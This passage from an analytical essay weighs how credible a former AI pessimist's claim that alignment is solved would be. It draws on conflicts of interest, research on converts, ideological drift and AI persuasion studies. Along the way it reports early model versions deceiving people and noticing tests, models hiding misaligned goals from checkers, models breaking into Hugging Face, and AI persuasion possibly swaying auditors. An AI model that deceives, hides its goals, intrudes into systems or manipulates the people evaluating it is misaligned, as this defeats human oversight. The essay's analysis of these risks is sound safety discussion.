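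In the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real but that the sum was too large to turn down casually, mentioning donations, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He said he would accept the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more about his role.

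An Anthropic employee in the same discussion thought the shares influenced him very little compared with his social surroundings, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know. Another reader answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Both could be right, because the employee may be a poor judge of his own motives and still be correct that friends matter more than shares. An experiment from 1959, cited by Schwardmann and colleagues, also suggests that bigger payments do not always change beliefs more. People who were paid $1 to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable later rated it 1.8 points more interesting, on an eleven-point scale, than people who were paid nothing. Those who were paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher than the unpaid group. The usual explanation is that $20 is a good enough reason to say something one does not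 believe, while people paid only $1 prefer to think they meant it. The experiment was small, but it is a reason not to assume that a researcher who gave up their shares would be free of bias.

Dates can also show that someone held an opinion before taking the job. On 17 December 2025, after about a month at Anthropic, Carlsmith posted a talk disputing one of the main arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argued that AI systems with strange, inhuman motives would not necessarily be catastrophic. He had based the talk on an essay he wrote before he joined, which his list of forum posts dates to 12 November.

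### Holden Karnofsky, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it until July 2023, then left for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. In Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, he said he would study which AI capabilities might make a global catastrophe more likely and how to catch early warning signs of them. He later joined Anthropic. When Rob Wiblin asked him in an interview what capability level would make him halt development, Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, replied that "it's not a capability threshold". He said he would stop if a very powerful system showed concrete signs of wanting to do harm. If nobody could tell whether it did, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade other companies or governments to act.

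These statements are compatible, though side by side they could suggest that he used to watch for dangerous capabilities and became more relaxed about them once he worked for a developer. Capabilities can show when danger begins, while the decision to stop depends on what else is true at the time. His answer about the uncertain cases is convenient for a company that would rather not stop, but it is also a sensible point about a race among several competitors. To tell whether his beliefs changed, listeners would need his answers to the same question before and after he moved, and these two remarks address different questions.

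Hubinger comes closer to providing this. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, before he joined Anthropic. In the November 2025 post in which he called alignment a hard, unsolved problem, he revisited three dangers whose probabilities he had estimated in a talk in early 2024. He had given a 5–10% chance that merely training ever larger models to predict text would produce a catastrophically misaligned one, and had now lowered this to 1–5%. He had put the chance that rewarding models for good results would accidentally bring out a bad character at 10–15%, and the chance of the third danger at 20–25%. This third danger arises when developers train models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as the head of a business does. Such training rewards gathering resources and influence, and a model that had acquired its own goals would have reason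 to hide them.

He did not give new figures for the second and third dangers. He still considered the third the most worrying, and thought researchers had hardly met it yet because developers had not done much training of that kind. He and his co-authors had first described it in 2019, before Anthropic existed, and several years and a change of employer had not made him noticeably more hopeful about it. He did become more hopeful about the danger he had always thought least likely, and lowered his odds of it by a factor of between 2 and 5. Outsiders can assess his reason, which was that models trained only to predict text had grown much larger without starting to pursue goals. But he was already at Anthropic when he gave the 2024 figures, so they cannot show what he would have said before he joined.

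Alex Turner began questioning some of the standard arguments for catastrophe before he joined Google DeepMind. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that a system trained with rewards need not end up wanting reward. Someone who learned of his views only after he joined might attribute them to the job. If the two are connected, the more likely reason is that people with such views are more willing to work for a developer.

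None of these four has declared alignment solved. Like the famous converts, they are too few and too well known to show how jobs usually affect beliefs.

### What employees can see

An employee may also know more than outsiders, who usually see a model only once it is finished. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates and that Anthropic removed most of this before release. Someone who tested only the released model would not know how bad the problem had been or how easily Anthropic had reduced it. That history is more useful than the finished model's good behaviour for judging whether alignment is solved, because the verdict is about whether a method works.

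Employees can also run experiments that outsiders cannot. Leike's team, for example, removed the dataset that had made a model aware of when it was being tested. But employees can usually run such experiments only on their own company's models.

The worked example can show how better information and biased judgement might combine. The original pessimist's figures are unchanged, and the others are also invented.

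| The pessimist | Detection rate | False-verdict rate | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works elsewhere | 30% | 1% | 30 | 77% |
| has a job that biases them and teaches them nothing | 40% | 4% | 10 | 53% |
| has a job that informs them without biasing them | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 92% |
| has a job that does both | 60% | 2% | 30 | 77% |

In the last row, the two effects cancel out, and the verdict is exactly as strong as it was before the pessimist took the job. So we can't tell whether someone's verdict is weaker just from knowing that they work for a developer. It depends on how much they have learned there and how much their judgement has suffered, and outsiders can observe the first more easily than the second.

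### Does candour now make a verdict more credible later?

Some employees speak openly about the danger. Hubinger did so while working at Anthropic, in a post adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". If one of these people later declared alignment solved, their earlier warnings would seem to show that they weren't just speaking for their employer.

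How much an employee's past warnings show about their independence depends on what the employee risked or gave up by publishing them. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that an employee is compromised, meaning that they would say "solved" whether or not it was true. In the worked example, a solved verdict from that employee would raise the listener's confidence that alignment is solved from 10% to only 19%. Now suppose the employee has published a warning that 80% of independent employees would publish, but only 10% of compromised ones. The chance that this employee is compromised falls from 20% to 3%, and a solved verdict soon afterwards would raise the listener's confidence from 10% to 47%.

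But an employee may risk very little by publishing a warning. Hubinger says his view of how hard alignment is comes close to the one a colleague's chart labels "Anthropic", and Leike, who helped lead the company's alignment work, also wrote publicly that the problem was unsolved. If half of the compromised employees would willingly publish the same warning, the chance that this one is compromised falls only to about 14%, and the later verdict brings the listener's confidence to 23%, barely more than before. Carlsmith's post is stronger evidence of independence than a general statement that alignment is hard, because he wrote that his own employer might help cause human extinction and might one day have to drop out of the race. But he wrote it before his first day and showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing.

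Signing a letter with more than 1,100 other people is safer than speaking alone, since an employer can hardly punish them all. The letter is good evidence that many employees felt free to take a public position, but much weaker evidence about any one of them.

Some outsiders would not see employees' warnings as candid. A commenter on Carlsmith's post had once thought that a warning against one's own financial interest would be especially convincing, but had since noticed that many people believe developers talk about extinction because it is good for business. He thought such warnings were still convincing inside a company, because colleagues know what a delay would do to the value of their shares. There is less room to dispute whose interest a verdict that alignment is solved would serve, because it would remove one of the main reasons for slowing down, and anyone who held shares would probably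 gain from it.

A candid warning also becomes weaker evidence of an employee's character over time. Suppose that an employee's warning, made against their own interests, reduced the chance of corruption to 3%, but each further year in the job brings another 5% chance. After three years, the total is about 17%, and a solved verdict would raise a listener's confidence that alignment was solved to only 21%. The old warning would have lost nearly all its value as evidence of character and would be useful mainly as a record of what the employee once thought a solution would require. Hubinger, for example, wrote that he expected the hard part to begin when models could hide their misalignment from the people checking them. If he later declared alignment solved, listeners could ask whether developers had been through that stage and how they knew.

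### When did the person say it?

To allow for all this, a listener can start by working out the order in which the person formed the opinion, first hoped for a job at a developer, and announced the verdict.

A verdict given before any job offer can count in full if the person was not looking for such a job. If they joined a developer within about a year of the verdict, it is worth asking when they first discussed the job. The verdict is still good evidence if they had published their main reasons before those discussions began.

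If someone gives the verdict after joining an AI developer, it is best compared with the last detailed opinion they published as an outsider. Listeners should ask what has happened since then that would also have changed an outsider's mind. If the answer is published results that independent people have repeated, the job should make little difference. If the person can point only to confidential results or a general impression from working with the models, their verdict should count for much less than an outsider's. In the worked example, even a 5% chance that the job would have produced the verdict anyway roughly halves the listener's confidence.

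People who have left can usually speak more freely, but Carlsmith notes that Anthropic once had secret agreements, since dropped, that stopped former staff from criticising it. Leaving also does not immediately make someone's judgement neutral. Spamann cites experiments in which people stayed biased towards their old side after their role ended, even though they no longer had any reason to favour it. For the first few months, then, a former employee's verdict that alignment is solved should count for only slightly more than a current employee's. It becomes more convincing if they have sold their shares, spent a year or two among people who disagree with them and still hold the same view. By then, though, the company will have replaced the models they had inside knowledge of.

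## Do people who change their minds publicly lose or gain standing?

Declaring alignment solved could win a pessimist a job at a developer, and it could also win or lose them friends, donors, readers and reputation. Psychologists and communication researchers who tested how audiences treat people who change their minds have found rewards as well as penalties, although economists have good theoretical reasons to expect penalties. The findings cast doubt on the common assumption that a pessimist would mostly lose by the declaration and would therefore make it only if they were sure.

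### Why a veteran might hide a change of mind

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project while other people judge how fast the manager learns. Wanting to look competent is enough to distort the manager's decisions. Early on, a big change of plan suggests that the manager has noticed something, so the manager exaggerates any new information. After many decisions, a big change also suggests that the earlier ones were mistaken, so the manager becomes too cautious and sticks to the old plan even when new information counts against it.

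Like the older manager, someone who has warned about AI for fifteen years may play down good news, because admitting its importance would raise questions about those warnings. Someone who began worrying last year and has already stopped may be overreacting, partly to look like a quick learner. On this theory, a long record makes a person's reversal more impressive and their silence less informative.

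A longtime pessimist can also become a newcomer again by joining a new institution or writing for a new audience. Some people there will not have followed the pessimist's earlier warnings or formed an opinion of their judgement, so a bold change of view might impress them.

The theory also assumes that changing course means admitting a mistake. A pessimist who said the danger had been real until alignment was solved would not be admitting one, and might lose much less standing.

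### Consistency as a sign of ability

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, give another reason to avoid a public reversal. In their model, a person chooses between two options twice. Strong people know which option is right for them, so they choose the same one both times. Weak people rely on imperfect hints, and the second hint may contradict the first. Observers can't see the hints, so they take a switch as proof of weakness. A weak person whose second hint contradicts the first will therefore stick with the old choice if

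αβ ≥ 1 − 2l

Here α is the share of strong people in the population, β is how much the person cares about looking strong compared with choosing correctly, and l is the person's remaining confidence in the old choice.

Suppose half of all people are strong and someone's confidence in their old choice has fallen to 40%. They will keep that choice if β, the weight they give their reputation, is at least 0.4, so even a mild concern for reputation is enough. If their confidence has fallen to 10%, they will keep it only if β is at least 1.6. Someone with a β of 2 or more will never switch, however strong the evidence, so an observer can learn nothing from their consistency.

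The model fits AI imperfectly because its right answer never changes. Alignment could be unsolved in one decade and solved in the next, and then a competent researcher should change their mind. Observers who understood that would have no reason to think less of the researcher, though some might anyway.

Falk and Zimmermann also tested whether people value consistency. They asked 64 students to estimate how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, and told them the number was the same in both. Another 32 students then each chose one of two estimators for a similar task, and earned more if the person they chose did well. The choosers saw only how far apart each estimator's two answers were. Three quarters chose the estimator whose answers were closer together.

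People also resist changing an answer once they have committed to it. In another of the experiments, 54 students estimated the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. About half first wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter noted. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth. The students who had already written down an estimate made less use of this information and earned less money. The later paper *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018) attributes this kind of stubbornness mainly to an internal desire to be consistent. A pessimist might therefore find it hard to recant even among people who would welcome it.

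Embarrassment about changing one's mind makes a verdict more reliable only if it prevents a larger share of false verdicts than of true ones. This could happen if it keeps pessimists with weak evidence from speaking but not those with strong evidence. If embarrassment instead halved both rates for the pessimist in the worked example, the detection rate would fall from 30% to 15% and the false-verdict rate from 1% to 0.5%. The likelihood ratio would still be 30, and a verdict would still move the listener from 10% to 77%, but silence would be even weaker evidence than before.

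### How audiences receive converts

When someone changes sides, onlookers might admire their honesty. In *The convert as a credible communicator*, Levine and Valle (1975) gave people a message against alcohol. They told some participants that it came from a former alcoholic and others that it came from someone who had never drunk. Even when the wording was identical, participants thought better of the former alcoholic and found the message more persuasive. Participants gave higher ratings when the former alcoholic spoke in the first person, and when he had drunk far more than they did rather than about as much.

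By analogy, the most extreme pessimists would get the most credit for recanting. But some of a former alcoholic's advantage as a convert may have come from knowing firsthand what alcohol does, rather than from the change itself. Having feared an AI catastrophe gives nobody comparable experience of a solution.

Lyons, Hasell and colleagues tested the idea of a costly signal more directly in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019). They showed each of 727 American adults one of three videos cut from Mark Lynas's speech about genetically modified crops. In the first, which was a minute and a half long, he only argued for the crops. In the second, which was about as long, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and gave his new ones. The third was over three minutes long and added his account of how he had changed his mind.

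Both conversion videos made his arguments seem stronger, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. This in turn shifted attitudes towards the crops by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. The shift through his credibility was about a fifteenth as large, and Lyons and colleagues concluded that credibility played no real part. Explaining how he changed his mind had no measurable added effect.

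So viewers apparently did not infer that Lynas was honest from the fact that he had lost something by changing his mind. But the experiment may understate how much credit they gave him. Although the first video did not mention his change of mind, 54% of those who saw it said afterwards that he had changed his mind, so the groups differed less than intended. Unlike the first video, the conversion videos also showed Lynas raising objections and rebutting them. Messages that do this tend to be more persuasive than one-sided messages, whoever delivers them. A lifelong supporter of the crops who answered the same objections might have done just as well.

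Credibility mattered more in a study of vaccine messages. In late 2020 and early 2021, before most Americans could get a COVID-19 vaccine, Conlin, Baker and colleagues compared messages from people who had overcome their doubts about vaccination with messages that simply recommended it (*Facing the Strain*, 2022). One group read about Jamie, who had been hesitant until a brother-in-law, a physician, said the vaccines were safe and effective (University of Kansas, *Study finds conversion messages effective in reaching vaccine-hesitant populations*, 2022). Such stories improved hesitant readers' attitudes and intentions. For the most hesitant, they worked by making the source seem more credible. For the less hesitant, the effect depended on how much they silently argued with the message.

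*Re-Routing Persuasion* (Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with unvaccinated adults, found that conversion stories again improved attitudes but did not directly reduce resistance to vaccination. The stories worked partly because readers thought the writer was like them. The University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations* describes an indirect effect on resistance among the most hesitant, who first saw the writer as similar, then found the argument stronger, then thought better of the vaccine.

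The contrast with Lynas may come from the audience. Only 8% of his viewers said they knew a lot about genetic modification, and most did not consider the issue very important, so few would have identified with his former self. The most vaccine-hesitant readers, however, could recognise their own doubts in Jamie's. If that explanation is right, a pessimist who declared alignment solved would be most credible to other people who fear AI, who are also the most likely to feel betrayed. These experiments cannot show which reaction would be stronger, because the participants were judging strangers, not friends or allies.

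### Leaders who abandon a moral position

Leaders who change a moral position tend to look worse. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) summarises 15 studies by Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, with nearly 6,000 participants. In one study, almost 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, either as a matter of justice or for practical reasons such as cost. They then learned that the politician had changed sides.

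Participants thought the politicians who had started from a moral position were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support, but no braver. Even people who agreed with the new position called them hypocrites, though slightly less often or less harshly. The effect was modest and clearest for hypocrisy. Fritz's *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* reports that the difference was statistically significant for hypocrisy in 11 of the 15 studies, for effectiveness in 5 of the 15, and for support in 3 of the 5 that measured it.

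A pessimist who has called it wrong to build superhuman AI has taken something close to a moral position. One who has said only that current methods are not good enough has taken a more practical position, and might be received more gently after changing their mind. Citing new facts may not help much. One politician in the studies turned against the death penalty after realising that courts can never be completely sure of guilt. His values had not changed, since he still described the issue as one of justice, but participants judged him a hypocrite anyway. A pessimist who said "I always wanted humanity to survive, and now I think it will" would be making the same kind of defence.

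Fritz doubts that these results apply to real leaders. The participants read a few lines about an invented politician, whereas people normally judge sincerity from someone's voice, expression and conduct over time. Politicians also have obvious reasons to say what voters want to hear. A researcher with years of essays and interviews gives an audience far more to judge by. Fritz also cites a study in which an invented president who backed down from a threat lost less support when he explained why. But that study made it fairly clear that backing down was the right decision, and a pessimist who declared alignment solved could not count on listeners knowing that the new view was right.

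When a politician had changed their mind after a powerful experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, participants thought them braver but no less hypocritical. Kellogg Insight describes later research that traces the charge of hypocrisy partly to surprise, since people expect moral beliefs to last. It suggests that people can protect themselves by saying beforehand that they might change their minds. Pessimists who have always said what would make them relax have partly done this. A pessimist's verdict that alignment is solved would be strong evidence because it would be surprising, but the surprise may also make the pessimist look insincere.

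### The net cost of recanting

A pessimist who declared alignment solved would probably lose standing with one group and gain it with another. Old friends might stop trusting them, donors who give to prevent a catastrophe might stop, and readers who subscribed for warnings might leave. Meanwhile, journalists would want interviews, conference organizers would send invitations, and companies might offer jobs. These are guesses, because nobody appears to have measured how audiences receive AI researchers who change their minds. But the second group is much larger, and the pessimist could easily gain more than they lost.

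Suppose a pessimist would gain 5 points of reputation for correctly declaring alignment solved and lose 95 for declaring it falsely. With nothing else at stake, they would speak once they were more than 95% confident, because at 95% the expected gain equals the expected loss. But they would also lose standing in their old circle and gain it in the new one, whether or not they were correct. Each point of net loss from that change raises the confidence they need by one percentage point, and each point of net gain lowers it by the same amount.

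The table assumes that the pessimist loses 20 points by leaving the old circle and starts out 5% confident that alignment is solved. The evidence column shows how many times more likely the evidence must be if alignment is solved than if it is not.

| Gain in the new circle | Confidence needed to speak | Evidence needed | Listener moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 99% | 1,881 | 99.5% |
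| 20 points | 95% | 361 | 98% |
| 35 points | 80% | 76 | 89% |
| 65 points | 50% | 19 | 68% |
| 110 points | 5% | 1 (none) | 10% |

The numbers are invented, and those in the last column are generous because they assume that the pessimist reads the evidence perfectly. Only the comparison between rows matters. In the second row, the pessimist's losses and gains in standing cancel out, but the declaration is still very strong evidence because someone who started at 5% needed a great deal to convince them. A small net loss of standing makes the evidence slightly stronger, but a larger one would keep the pessimist silent. If the new circle offered less than 15 points, even a pessimist who was completely certain would say nothing.

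A net gain in standing weakens the evidence more. If the new circle offers 65 points, the pessimist declares alignment solved when they think it only as likely as not. At 110 points, they declare it solved without having changed their mind. A listener who assumed that the losses and gains cancelled, when the new circle offered 65 points, would be 98% confident that alignment was solved instead of 68%.

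Losing standing after a public change of mind is evidence of honesty only if the speaker expected the loss. If a pessimist expected the declaration to ruin them and it made them famous, the fame is no reason to doubt their honesty. Nor is abuse a reason to put more trust in someone who expected applause. Patrick Moore's later work for industries he had once opposed, for example, would count against the honesty of his first break with Greenpeace only if he had expected that work at the time.

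The reception would also depend on the date. In January 2026, when Leike and Dalrymple were publishing hopeful views, a pessimist who recanted would have joined other respected figures. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the same announcement would probably have met a colder reception among researchers, so making it would have been a greater risk. The timing affects how much social pressure helps or hinders the announcement, but not whether the pessimist's reasons are good.

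How much standing people lose by changing their minds also depends on how many others have already done so. The first member of a close group to declare alignment solved might lose most of their friends. If half the group had already done so, the next would lose far fewer and might get some old friends back. Once nearly everyone had changed sides, the remaining pessimists would be the ones losing standing for their opinion. Their continued disagreement would then deserve more attention than another convert's agreement, provided they were still following the evidence.

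### Persuasive converts and reliable ones

The experiments on converts measured how people reacted. None compared converts who were right with converts who were wrong, so they cannot show whether anyone should trust a convert more. Jamie's story made the most hesitant readers trust its source, but Jamie had run no tests and was passing on what a physician in the family had said. The evidence that the vaccines were safe came from clinical trials, and a similar story about a worthless treatment might have been just as persuasive. Lyons and colleagues themselves warn that people could use conversion stories to mislead the public about science.

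Falk and Zimmermann's letter-counting experiment allows a comparison between what people believed and what was true. In a separate group of 72 students, nobody was choosing an estimator, so students had nothing to gain by looking consistent. Those whose two answers were closer together tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.43. In the main group, each student could win €10 by being chosen as an estimator. Their two answers differed by only 17 on average, compared with 54 in the separate group, because people kept their second answer close to their first. Consistency in the main group had no detectable connection with accuracy, yet most of the students choosing an estimator still preferred it.

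Changes of mind about AI could also lose their value as evidence if people gained much from them. If researchers noticed that converts got interviews and invitations, more of them would convert for weak reasons, and audiences might stay impressed long after conversions had become uninformative. Steady pessimism could lose its value in the same way inside a group that rewards it.

People can also judge a change of mind too harshly. The politician who worried about executing innocent people had a good reason, whether or not he was a hypocrite. An audience that dismissed a pessimist as a hypocrite or a sell-out might ignore a correct verdict. Sincerity matters mainly when listeners cannot examine the evidence themselves.

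A pessimist could make a declaration more convincing, but no more likely to be true, by telling it in the first person and dwelling on how frightened they used to be. One precaution is to give the technical argument to competent reviewers without the author's name or story. The author's past hardly matters if the argument persuades them. People who are persuaded only once they know who wrote it are relying on the author's judgement, and they need to ask what the author expected to gain.

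## Can a pessimist come to think alignment solved without new evidence?

A pessimist with nothing to gain could sincerely declare alignment solved even if researchers had learned nothing new about it. They might have started using "solved" to mean something easier. Their opinion might have drifted over the years through tiredness, habit or the influence of people around them. Or long conversations with AI systems might have persuaded them. A listener who checked only for money and ambition would miss these causes.

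### When "solved" comes to mean something easier

Suppose that in 2027 a researcher is 97% sure that the models on sale do what their makers intend, but only 20% sure that anyone knows how to align a system more capable than people. When a journalist asks her whether alignment is solved, she takes the question to be about the more capable systems and says no. By 2031, nearly everyone she works with uses "alignment" to mean that a product behaves well. When another journalist asks her the same question, she says yes, even though nobody has discovered anything relevant and her two estimates haven't changed.

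Both answers are sincere, and she may not notice that she has answered two different questions. She is just as doubtful as before about systems beyond human ability, so a listener should stay at the worked example's starting estimate of 10%. A listener who knew only her answers would think a pessimist had changed her mind and would go to 77%.

People can also change how rare they expect failures to be. In the forum discussion *Would you agree that AI R&D and datacenter security are safety-critical domains?*, one participant describes an "alignment uncanny valley", where models fail so rarely that people are tempted to trust them with sensitive work, but nobody can make failures as rare as that work requires. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. Someone who gives it 20 tasks a day would wait almost 14 years, on average, for a failure, while a company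 that ran it on 10 million tasks a day would see about 100 failures daily. A pessimist who used to think about the company's problem but has since spent years as an ordinary user might go from calling the model unsafe to calling the same model safe.

A pessimist could also reclassify the failures. In his dialogue with Alfour, Dalrymple (davidad) compared a model that still tries to deceive its users to a calculus student who has grasped differentiation but makes mistakes in an exam. That student makes different mistakes from one who never understood, and improves more with practice. Dalrymple may be right, but someone who reasoned this way could go from counting every lie as a failure of alignment to counting the same lies as slips by a model that had basically understood.

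Dalrymple has also changed what he is aiming for. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the notes to a later interview in 2026, quotes him as having been "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", meaning he wanted mathematical proof that a system would behave safely. He now also speaks of "Bodhisattva as an Alignment Target", after the Buddhist ideal of a being who seeks enlightenment for the sake of others. A system could meet either standard without meeting the other. Because he announced the change, listeners can allow for it, which they couldn't do if he had kept using the word "alignment" without saying his target had changed.

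Some people stop believing that there was a problem to solve. The forum post *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* describes someone who had thought for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat. David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity changed their mind, not news about AI systems. If this person called the problem solved, they would mean that pessimists had misunderstood it all along. Listeners would have to judge Deutsch's philosophy, and could not treat the claim as a report that researchers had succeeded.

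A pessimist can reasonably change what they mean by "solved." Models already outdo expert humans at some tasks, so a researcher might argue that people have begun to test alignment beyond human ability. But people can still check most of what those models produce, so researchers have not yet reached Leike's hard problem.

### Company, fatigue and habit

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how public alarm about AI had faded by March. A few years earlier, more than 30,000 people had signed a letter demanding a pause in development. Since then, people had started using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. They had grown used to the technology, though nobody had refuted the warnings. The alarm returned among researchers that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

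The same could happen to a pessimist who uses AI every day without harm. That experience is good evidence that current models are safe for ordinary tasks, but it shows little about systems beyond human ability, because most pessimists never predicted that early models would cause a catastrophe. A pessimist who is tired of warning people is probably more likely to go quiet than to announce that the danger is over, so fatigue mainly makes silence harder to interpret.

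Peers can keep people pessimistic as well as make them hopeful. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Someone who leaves that circle hears the case for catastrophe less often. If their estimate of the risk then falls, they may be drifting, or correcting an earlier drift toward pessimism.

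US Supreme Court justices serve for life and vote in public, so political scientists have good records of how their positions change over decades. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) examined the 26 justices who had served ten or more terms since 1937. It used a statistical model that places each justice on a scale from liberal to conservative every term, based only on their votes. Justices who never served together can be compared through the colleagues they shared.

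Twenty-two of the 26 justices moved significantly during their careers. Twelve became more liberal, seven became more conservative, and three changed direction along the way. Most commentators had assumed that experienced lawyers with settled philosophies would not change. David Souter probably held the middle position on the court in his first two terms, but ended up close to its most liberal member. William Rehnquist, whom newspapers called a reliable conservative for over thirty years, moved considerably towards the centre after he became Chief Justice in 1986.

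So judges, at least, can gradually change position despite a long public record. This doesn't mean that 85% of AI pessimists will become optimists, because justices moved in both directions, and many, like Rehnquist, became less extreme without changing sides. A pessimist who declared alignment solved would have moved much further than most justices did.

We also can't tell from the votes why a justice moved. One justice might learn from hundreds of cases that courts cannot apply the death penalty fairly, while another absorbs the opinions of friends, and the two could cast identical votes for twenty years. Rehnquist's move began when he took on a new role and gained a new colleague, Antonin Scalia, but he was also hearing new cases and getting older. We can't separate the effects of these changes.

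Asking the justices would not have settled it. Harry Blackmun voted to keep existing death penalty laws in 1972 and rejected the death penalty altogether in 1994. In between, he told a reporter that he was no more liberal than before, and he maintained that the court had moved around him. Yet he also said he would be disappointed in a justice who did not grow. When someone asked Owen Roberts about his shift of 1937, he replied that nobody knows why a judge decides as he does and that "maybe the breakfast he had has something to do with it." Hugo Black flatly denied that his philosophy had changed, although his votes became steadily more conservative.

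Epstein and colleagues also had to assume that if all the justices appear to move equally in one direction, the cases have changed and not the justices. Their model therefore cannot detect a shift that affects the whole court. If every AI pessimist became more hopeful at the same pace, a similar model would show no change in any of them.

Farnsworth (2007), in *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices*, questioned how much such scores can prove about drift. According to *Ideological Drift Within the United States Supreme Court*, he argued that the scores show a change in behaviour but not how much it matters.

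Drift may be even harder to separate from learning with AI, because a pessimist's friendships and habits would change over the same years in which researchers published new results. Slow drift could also change someone's view a lot without their noticing. If drift multiplied the odds a pessimist gave to alignment being solved by 1.5 every year, someone who started at 5% would be at only about 7% after a year but would reach 95% in less than fifteen years. This assumes that the drift always goes in the same direction, which wasn't true of every justice.

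### How persuasive are the systems being judged?

A pessimist might also be persuaded by the AI systems they study, whereas a change of meaning or drift can happen without persuasion. AI systems can be very persuasive, and a pessimist has to spend time with them to study them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A computer randomly assigned each person to an AI system, a human or a neutral chat about another topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

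The humans had good reason to try hard. The best in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
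| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |

In a later round, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them, and the number of claims was closely correlated with how far people's views moved. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

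False claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up. An alignment researcher could check a model's technical claims better than these participants could check claims about policy, but even an expert can't look up whether a model is honest about its own motives.

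When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One chat with an AI is therefore unlikely to overturn a pessimist's settled opinion.

Nobody has tested the effect of thousands of chats. Dalrymple thinks a person needs a thousand hours of conversation before they can judge a new model quickly, which equals almost 4,300 of these 14-minute chats. If each chat left a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, 48 chats would be enough to move someone from 5 to 95 on the agreement scale. The shifts almost certainly would not add up so neatly, and the effect might level off after a few conversations. The experiment also differs from a researcher's daily use in a more basic way, because its models were instructed to persuade.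 Still, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion to influence its auditors.

### A dilemma about long conversations

In 2026, Ivan Vendrov applied this worry to Dalrymple, who had become hopeful largely through very long use of language models. Vendrov thought the models might have misled an expert into believing they would remain good however powerful they became, in which case the field should keep a reserve of safety researchers who do not talk to models. The other possibility he saw was that Dalrymple was right and technical alignment was basically solved, so alignment researchers could stop working on it.

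Several people who replied to Vendrov rejected the choice between deception and a solution as the explanation for Dalrymple's opinion. One thought that talking to models gives some real evidence about how they will behave when they are more capable, but that Dalrymple had put too much weight on it, as people often do with evidence. The same person added that today's models may behave fairly well because alignment researchers worked hard on them, in which case that good behavior would be a poor reason for the researchers to stop.

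Another person attributed such a change of mind to affection. People who devote themselves to a subject tend to grow fond of it and play down its horrors, as some economists do with capitalism and some military enthusiasts do with war. They also usually understand the subject far better than other people do. The person who suggested this admitted to loving the models too. Someone else thought that the longer people talk to a model that seems nice, the harder they find it to imagine the model ever betraying them.

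Others accepted that Dalrymple might be right about current models but doubted that future ones would resemble them. One compared the situation to evolution building a well-behaved primitive brain and then adding a prefrontal cortex. Another pointed out that Dalrymple had claimed only a better starting point, not a solution. Vendrov conceded that his summary did not represent Dalrymple fairly. He also said he did not expect conclusive evidence for either possibility, so researchers could not stop working on alignment after all.

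Nothing in the exchange shows that a model misled Dalrymple. Language models cannot have given him his belief in a natural idea of goodness, because he held it long before they existed. They could have made the belief seem better supported than it was, but that could happen to anyone who talks to them for long enough, so the effect of exposure in general needs examining.

### Does long exposure retrain the user?

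Gabriel Alfour's objection in Alfour and davidad applies even if the model deceives no one. He thinks people adapt to whatever they spend time with, much as a model changes when developers fine-tune it on new examples. If people regularly see one thing followed by another, the first will remind them of the second, whatever they believe about the connection. Someone who has to inspect thousands of portraits of the same politician will develop a taste in them. People also start to imagine how their regular companions would react to an idea, even if they don't respect those companions. Alfour thinks intelligence doesn't protect people from any of this.

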